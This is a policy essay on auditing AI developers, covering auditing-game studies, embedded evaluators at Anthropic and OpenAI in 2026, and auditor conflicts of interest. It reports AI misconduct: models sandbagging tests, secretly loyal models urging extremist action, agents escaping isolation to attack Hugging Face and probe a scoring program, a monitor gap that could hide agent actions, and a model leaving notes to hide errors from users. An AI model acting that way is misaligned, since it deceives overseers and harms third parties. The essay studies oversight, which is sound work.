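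The evidence is mixed on the next premise, that access to the weights lets auditors find more. AuditBench counts against it, at least for a small agent. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested it with human auditors at the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit FAR.AI. Two of their five models were sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than they could. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading outputs, trying different prompts and running probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They caught one of the sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three of the sound models.

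The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average. The probes had done better than reading outputs, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors couldn't tell when the probes were right.

One result strongly favours deeper access. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the test task restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it couldn't reliably show which ones were. But an auditor with more than black-box access can train a model this way to measure what it is capable of, without settling whether it was sandbagging.

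The last premise concerns what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning access to training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. They argued that auditors can use this material to decide where to look and to trace a fault to its source. The later experiments support this premise more strongly than the others. Searching the training data was one of two things key to success in Anthropic's hidden-objective game, and it was the most successful method in Lamerton and Roger's study of secret loyalty.

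*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any useful audit, and asks when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests show how the system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than handing over the weights. The auditing games suggest that an auditor needs the weights to bring out hidden abilities, and the training data to find a fault without knowing where to look. They don't suggest that an auditor with more access will always find more. Casper and colleagues were right that black-box access is not enough, but so far the gains from examining internals have been smaller and less reliable than they expected. That could change, since Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

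### Whether planted faults are a fair test

All these experiments used planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Narrow extra training tends to change a small part of a model's internals in a way that researchers can read. A fault that arises in ordinary training may be spread more widely.

The work of Wang and colleagues suggests that planting a fault can also make it *harder* to find. An earlier set of test models had been trained to answer only yes or no, and they gave no reasons when an auditor asked for them. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. The logit lens, a white-box tool that estimates partway through a model's computation which words it is likely to produce, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. The cruder original training had apparently damaged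 the models in ways that hid the evidence. But the pattern differed for models with a planted bias about patients' sex, where those closest to normal in conversation showed less evidence of the bias.

The success rates on real models could therefore be higher or lower, and a tool that does well on one kind of planted fault may fail on another. There is some evidence from outside the games, where Anthropic's agents found behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss". Nobody knows what other behaviour the agents may have missed.

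The objection matters less when the worry is a dishonest developer, who would plant the fault on purpose, as the researchers did, and could spend far more on doing it well.

### Looking for favouritism

One of the AuditBench behaviours resembles the example of an assistant that slants some answers towards its developer's interests. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. It did better when it had the model write the user's messages. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent compared how it treated people from different companies. With this method, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two models with weaker training against confession, and in 14 of 16 on the other.

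That model had a definite trigger, and an agent that found it could bring out the behaviour repeatedly. The hypothetical assistant slants one relevant answer in a thousand at random, so there is no trigger to find. In AuditBench, the agent could write 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, in each run. That is enough for 250 questions of 100 tokens each, which gives a 22% chance of getting even one slanted answer. With 2,100 relevant questions, about as many as the conversations in the Anthropic audit, the chance rises to 88%. But the auditor would then have to notice one oddly warm product recommendation among 2,100 answers, when Petri's summaries had left out open sabotage. Comparing average answers about the developer and its rivals wouldn't help much, because such a rare slant barely changes the average.

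With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model internally represents that a question concerns its own developer, but this wouldn't reveal a slant, because a fair model must also represent this to understand the question. Comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint might be more useful. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an agent identified the subject of extra training much better by comparing internal activity before and after the training than by asking questions. If the subject were the developer's products and lawsuits, the auditor would know where to concentrate the questions. The developer would have to supply a checkpoint from before the slant was introduced.

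Training data and records could reveal the slant most directly. Auditors might find, for example, a batch of sample answers that all praise the company, or a reward signal that scores such answers higher. The data and records would also help show whether anyone intended the slant, unless the developer withheld the relevant files.

### A model secretly loyal to its company's leaders

The extreme form of favouritism is secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that secret loyalty to the leaders of institutions is a major risk factor for an AI-assisted seizure of power.

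Lamerton and Roger built small test models from three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model was loyal to one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise, it behaved like a normal assistant. In new conversations that met these conditions, the models encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time.

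They then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and several of the methods from AuditBench. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they also knew what kind of situation triggered the behaviour but not whom it served. Once they knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17% of 30 attempts on one model, and many of the others still found nothing.

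False accusations were also a problem. When the test conversations supplied both the name and the right situation, the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of them even without loyalty training. An auditor would need to run the same test on a comparable model before accusing anyone.

An auditor who suspects that a model is loyal to a company's leaders has a short list of names to try. The auditor would still have to guess which situations bring out the loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger warn that testing every combination of name and situation quickly becomes impractical.

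Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger took random samples of 100 training conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was part of the loyalty training, 5 of the 7 with the highest rating came from that training. When the proportion was about one in 32, 1 of the 3 with the highest rating did. A sample of 100 would contain roughly 12 planted conversations in the first case and 3 in the second, so most of them did not get the top rating, but an auditor needs to find only one to start asking questions.

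This result may be too optimistic for real cases. The planted conversations stood out because they encouraged violence and sabotage, and Lamerton and Roger caution that a more sophisticated attacker might evade data checks entirely. The auditor also has to receive the real training data, and if the model serves the company's leaders, they can probably decide what the auditor sees. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, only an AAL-4 audit could rule that out.

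Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods. They point to earlier work in which simple probes detected models with a hidden trigger, and suggest that probes might work here too. White-box methods are particularly attractive in this case because a model's loyalty to leaders has to be somewhere in its weights, even if the leaders delete a training file. An auditor with the weights of the model in use therefore has the evidence, even if current tools can't reliably read it.

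## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Managers at AI companies decide what outside evaluators can see, just as the researchers who set the puzzle did in the auditing games. Until 2026 they mostly let outsiders test a model for a few days or weeks before its release. In the autumn of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for months with access to its internal systems. Both companies had signed the White House accord, and NPR reported that both were already expanding their work with outside evaluators after a series of incidents in which AI systems had misbehaved, the best known being a break-in by OpenAI's agents.

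### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had meant to keep them isolated, but between 11 and 13 July many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

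The three outside investigators were two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR published the findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers.

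To read everything themselves, the three investigators would each have had to get through almost 4,000 messages and files a day for six days. They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead, and acknowledged in their report that these agents have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote on X that the agents' analyses often missed key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. He also said that he and his colleagues lacked good ways to oversee many AI agents working together.

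These doubts affect the conclusion about the agents' aim more than the message counts, which anyone with the records can redo. That conclusion depends on which messages the AI readers picked out and how they summarised them. Automated summaries had obscured two of the three saboteurs in Anthropic's test of its own audit, and the Hugging Face records were far larger. The finding about the aim is best read as the considered opinion of three experts who could check only part of the record themselves.

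According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

METR and Redwood ran a separate review inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

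METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitors' view. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes. Their findings apply only to the system as it stood up to 21 July, because OpenAI was expanding it during the review.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers can't tell whether a subject missing from the summary was never examined or was taken out by OpenAI. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

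Two researchers found in three weeks what OpenAI's own staff had missed, which is a good argument for outside review. But OpenAI learned far more from the review than anyone else did.

### METR's place at Anthropic

In negotiations over the next arrangements, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Information needed to judge a model's risks can also be valuable to a rival. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

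Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared this to banking supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous in one respect, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose who examines it.

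Anthropic's outside evaluators fall into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Anthropic can still require redactions in the upper two tiers, but evaluators may publicly challenge those redactions.

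### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task.

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions, which it calls subversion. The worry has some basis, since OpenAI had earlier published findings that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

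METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, in which METR would examine the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour after training. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will help monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

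| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six METR employees, with company laptops and office space | Apollo: six people |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Apollo: four months. METR: a first phase limited to one training run |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Apollo: selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, code and monitoring systems. METR: checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from the chosen run. Transluce: approved models and safety documents. Goodfire: "deep access" to models and systems |
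| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, outside the excluded subjects | Apollo: employees whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo may suggest names. Transluce: approved researchers |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories defined in advance | Apollo: OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
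| Publication | METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo: two reports. Goodfire: findings as the work goes on |
| Disputes | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | OpenAI has a dispute procedure. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what employees tell it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety check, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation, or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that an outsider would find hardest to get any other way.

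None of Apollo's four claims would cover the hypothetical assistant that slants one answer in a thousand towards its developer, because Apollo looks for models that work against their developer's intentions and this slant would serve those intentions. METR has a somewhat better chance of finding such a slant because of its broader role at Anthropic, where an employee who knew about it could tell a METR researcher working nearby.

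### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many safety researchers thought the November terms fell well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation.

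Von Arx also complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. Interviews and messages matter because they reveal things outsiders didn't know to ask about. Assessors get only the training records they think to request, but a casual message might mention a problem that no one had written up.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and welcomed the pilots, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the 12 September promise.

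OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

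Ahmad's claim is fair but incomplete. OpenAI is providing training data and intermediate checkpoints for selected work, and auditors have found these the most useful or have most often lacked them. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't excuse the shortfall, because Altman set his own standard when he compared the evaluators to employees. Unlike the evaluators, few employees have to notify the company before a serious conversation with a colleague.

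OpenAI had also wanted some control over when findings were published. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles included time to fix problems first. Software companies commonly ask for this because publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when a finding is about a management decision, which attackers can't exploit.

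### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most substantial result so far of deep access to a developer. The work began before the October agreement and was separate from it. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. Faster progress matters for safety because it leaves less time to find and correct dangerous behaviour in each new model.

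In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, along with an updated review that anticipated changes to that section. METR started from Anthropic's written argument in these reviews, but in the autumn it could start from the company's data.

METR worked with internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own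 development?*

METR attributed most of the company's acceleration to AI, mainly to people using models as research assistants, and saw signs that models working entirely on their own would soon contribute more. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the company's training compute.

In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This can be consistent with a doubling because the two figures measure different things. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the self-reports are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores.

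The overall conclusion is less certain than the benchmark figure suggests. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range for the speed-up in capabilities as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR's researchers disagreed on some points, and their estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which benchmarks measure better than they measure open-ended research. METR also reported that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, which is a weaker claim than that there are none.

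Anthropic's own estimates had been lower or less definite. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its August risk report, did not yet believe AI assistance had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic had lost some confidence in that judgement because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. Its report compared the speed of research with and without AI, whereas METR compared the recent pace with the earlier one, so the two estimates don't directly contradict each other.

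Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the assessment's headline figure, writing in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. As an outsider, she could compare the company's conduct with its own policy and publish her view. Anthropic promised its own report on where it stood.

### What readers can infer despite the redactions

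Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

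Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called the decision a trade-off.

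His reason is plausible, because a detailed account of which uses of AI speed up research most would be very useful to a competitor. But the same reason could be given for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and a reader has no way to tell which kind of evidence was withheld.

Readers can still learn a fair amount, because METR saw the evidence and reached a definite conclusion, and McCandlish agreed with much of it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which suggests the evidence changed their minds. METR takes no payment for such assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models.

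The conclusion looks unwelcome to Anthropic, but that alone is not a reason to trust it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down while METR was at work, so a finding that his own company was speeding up was awkward. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may well like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

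Readers can't reproduce the result from public information either, because the estimate draws partly on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump, at the Claude Mythos model, with no other change in the pace. Readers can check even less of the analysis of bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted it. They know what METR concluded about whether progress could accelerate further, but not how it weighed the evidence.

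The assessment is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up than it is for any forecast of what comes next. Readers have a measurement of the speed-up, an interval and an independent team's examination of the scores, but for a forecast they have to rely on METR's judgement of material that both METR and Anthropic's researchers found hard to interpret.

### Leaked secrets and overstretched evaluators

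Giving evaluators deep access creates security risks for the developer. Evaluators might take secrets to rivals, and attackers might find an evaluator's computers easier to break into than the developer's own. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that lets programs use publicly available models. Such a key is much less valuable than unreleased weights or training methods, but a small nonprofit that holds notes on several competing laboratories is an attractive target.

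The simplest protection is to keep the material on the developer's premises, as OpenAI did in the summer when it supplied the devices and escorted the visitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These measures reduce the risk of a leak without necessarily limiting what the evaluator may examine. But an escort can discourage frank conversation, which may be why METR asked for private interviews.

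Employee-level access also takes up evaluators' time, because it gives them as many documents as an employee gets. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access to Anthropic but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. Large banks, by comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate.

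Krell sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point, since three people there had more records than they could read. AI agents are the obvious way to get through more records, but METR's experience shows that the agents' work needs checking too. A developer could also help by paying for more evaluators or by organising its records so that outsiders can search them, but either would make the evaluators more dependent on the company they are examining.

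## Who chooses, pays and accredits the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Critics argue that this gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Their argument has five premises:

1. The developer chooses the auditor.
2. The developer pays the auditor.
3. After a harsh report, the developer can drop the auditor or refuse it access.
4. The auditor wants the future work or access.
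5. Readers can't easily tell a lenient audit from a strict one that found nothing.

Without the fifth premise the argument would be weak, because an auditor known to be lenient would soon have nothing to sell.

Suppose future work for a client is worth *V* to the auditor, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by *p*. A lenient report has a chance *q* of being exposed, which would cost the auditor *L* in fines, lost customers or a lost licence. Leniency is then profitable whenever *pV* is greater than *qL*. An auditor who expects five more yearly audits at $1 million each, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an AAL-2 audit, has $5 million at stake, ignoring its own costs. If a harsh report makes losing the client 20 percentage points more likely, leniency is worth $1 million. With a 2% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make leniency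 unprofitable.

This can affect even an honest auditor. It may pick an easier test, or accept an explanation it would have questioned from a stranger. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other ties that can have the same effect. An assessor may rely on one company for most of its contracts, or its staff may hope to work there later. Staff may also own shares in an AI company, because many people with the right skills used to work at one and usually can't sell their shares for some time.

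### Evaluators who take no fee

METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, so the second premise is false in its case. The first and third still hold, since a developer decides whether to give METR access and whether to do so again. METR has disclosed, as NPR reported, that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies". In the arithmetic above, *V* would then be the value of access instead of fees. That value could be very large for an organisation that exists to study the newest models.

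METR's record doesn't suggest that it has gone easy on developers. Its researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and said publicly that Anthropic had redacted much of their best evidence. Relying on developers for access may do more harm earlier, when the evaluator agrees to the terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

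Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test it. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Even with completely honest reporting, four days of testing are less likely to find a problem than a month of testing. The public knows about the short deadline because SecureBio disclosed it under the same standard.

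### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best direct evidence on whether such incentives change what auditors report comes from industrial pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Some plants kept this system. The others got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings re-checked by other people.

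Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully, and the share of plants falsely reported as compliant fell substantially. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution.

The experiment chose at random which plants got the new system, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the result. But it changed several things at once, so the overall comparison can't show how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund made it harder for a plant to punish an honest auditor, which lowers *p*. Re-checks made a false reading more likely to come to light, which raises *q*. A government that copied only the central fund might see a much smaller improvement.

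Honest reports reduced pollution because the plants also faced a numerical limit and a regulator that could act on violations, which gave them a reason to avoid an unfavourable audit. Honest audits of AI developers would change less if nobody had the power to respond to them.

### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor that depends on its client has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors of smoke and waste water had, and readers of its report probably have less chance of noticing.

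The remedy is harder to apply to AI audits. A second inspector can return to a chimney, take another reading cheaply and compare it with a legal limit. An AI audit rarely produces one number, and two competent teams can honestly disagree. In the sandbagging game, honest experts wrongly accused some models of deliberately underperforming, so a wrong conclusion alone is poor evidence that an auditor was lenient.

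Some parts of an AI audit can still be re-checked. A second auditor can compare the dates on test records with the developer's schedule, or repeat an evaluation on the same checkpoint with the same settings. To allow the repeat, the developer would have to keep that checkpoint and give the second auditor access to it.

An accrediting body could also adapt the auditing games by giving auditors a mixture of sound models and models with planted faults, then publishing how many each auditor classified correctly. This would measure skill but reveal little about leniency, because an auditor who knows it is being tested has no client to please. To test for leniency, a developer would have to help slip a faulty model or a false record into a real audit.

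Random assignment also works best with many auditors who can do the same job. AI has few large developers and few qualified evaluators, who have different specialities. SecureBio's biologists, for example, couldn't take over Goodfire's work on model internals. An assigning body could pick at random within each speciality, but with only two or three candidates, the developer could often guess which one it would get next.

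### Arthur Andersen and the auditor of auditors

Arthur Andersen was one of the largest accounting firms in the world and the auditor of Enron, an American energy company. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and that it ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse in 2001 wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions, and Andersen did not survive the scandal.

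The Enron case is evidence against the view that concern for reputation keeps auditors honest, since few firms had more reputation to lose than Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. One explanation is that exposure seemed unlikely. Another is that the partners who handled the account gained from keeping it, while the whole firm bore the risk.

In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects the firms auditing listed companies and can punish them. The same law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It let companies keep paying their auditors, but made a committee of the board, instead of the managers, responsible for hiring them. Congress therefore relied more on making bad auditors likelier to be caught, and worse off if they were, than on cutting the financial tie, whereas the Gujarat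 experiment did both.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a nonprofit whose standards need final government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They chose this form so that it would have public authority but adapt as quickly as a private organisation.

No such body exists yet, and a conflict of interest resembling Andersen's has already appeared. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR reported that the two companies' press releases didn't acknowledge or address the potential conflict. There is no evidence that it has influenced any finding, but Accenture could lose its other business with Anthropic if its evaluators upset the company.

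### Five remedies compared

**Pooled funding** would stop an auditor's income from depending on any one developer. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, each top company would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $10 million would cover at least 16 AAL-1 audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate any assessor that had worked with one company for a set period.

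The money would still come mainly from the companies being assessed. No company could punish a particular assessor on its own, but if contributions were voluntary, several unhappy companies could shrink the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. A compulsory levy would be safer, but it would require a law.

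**Random assignment** prevents a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. Its drawbacks are that auditors are scarce and that each new one must learn how the company works. Long assignments reduce this repeated learning but give the auditor and developer more time to become friendly.

**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them in both directions, because a former employee may be reluctant to criticise old colleagues and an auditor may be hoping for a job with the developer. But these periods shrink an already small pool of experts.

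**Disclosure of interests** is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to start with. It helps readers decide how far to trust a report, as METR's statement about its access does, but it leaves the incentive in place. Readers may also not know how to use the information, because nobody can say how much free computing power softens an auditor's conclusions.

**A body that audits the auditors** could re-check their work and remove the bad ones. Of the five, it has the best chance of catching leniency after the fact, provided its staff can see the same confidential evidence the auditors saw. It would also have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the auditors do.

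Under all five, a developer can still refuse access to evaluators that take no fees. Only a legal right of access, or a credible threat of consequences for refusing, would change that.

### Who would do the work

Evaluation organisations were still small in 2026, as the six-person teams at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest. Koivula and Tlaie wrote that many assessors were so small that they risked becoming financially dependent on developers, and that philanthropy filled part of the funding gap. They considered philanthropy too unpredictable to support a large auditing industry. An evaluator funded by donations also depends on a few donors instead of its clients.

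A law that requires audits creates paying customers for them, and this should attract accounting and consulting firms. Those firms have staff and experience with auditing procedures, but they also have other services to sell to the same developers. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that Illinois has required an audit by a profession that does not yet exist.

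### The rules that would create an audit market

By December 2026, two states had passed laws on AI auditing, members of Congress had proposed a federal one, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord. None of these required a developer to be audited that year.

| Rule and status | Who appoints the auditor | Who accredits it | What is published | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
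| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | The developer | No designated body | A summary and a redacted report | No automatic penalty, but the attorney general can sue over violations |
| California SB 813, signed September 2026; criteria due by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an audit | A state agency designates qualified organisations | The agency's criteria for designation | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit |
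| California AB 1405, signed September 2026; registry due by 2029 | The client | The state registers auditors without endorsing them | The auditor's details and procedures; the audit report goes to the client | Nothing automatic for the client |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026 | The developer, for a yearly compliance audit | The Commerce Department licenses the organisations that assess the largest developers | Developers' safety frameworks | Licensed assessors prescribe corrective action |
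| White House Accord, signed September 2026; voluntary | The company | None in NPR's account | No duty in NPR's account | No penalty in NPR's account |

Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, according to Malackowski and Malackowski.

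Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed its own safety framework and met related duties. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a consulting relationship like Accenture's would count. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

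This gives Illinois auditors a right to evidence that METR and Apollo have had to negotiate for, but the developer can still choose a different auditor the following year. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect, to find and fix problems early. This is sensible, but a company could also use trials to find the most lenient auditor.

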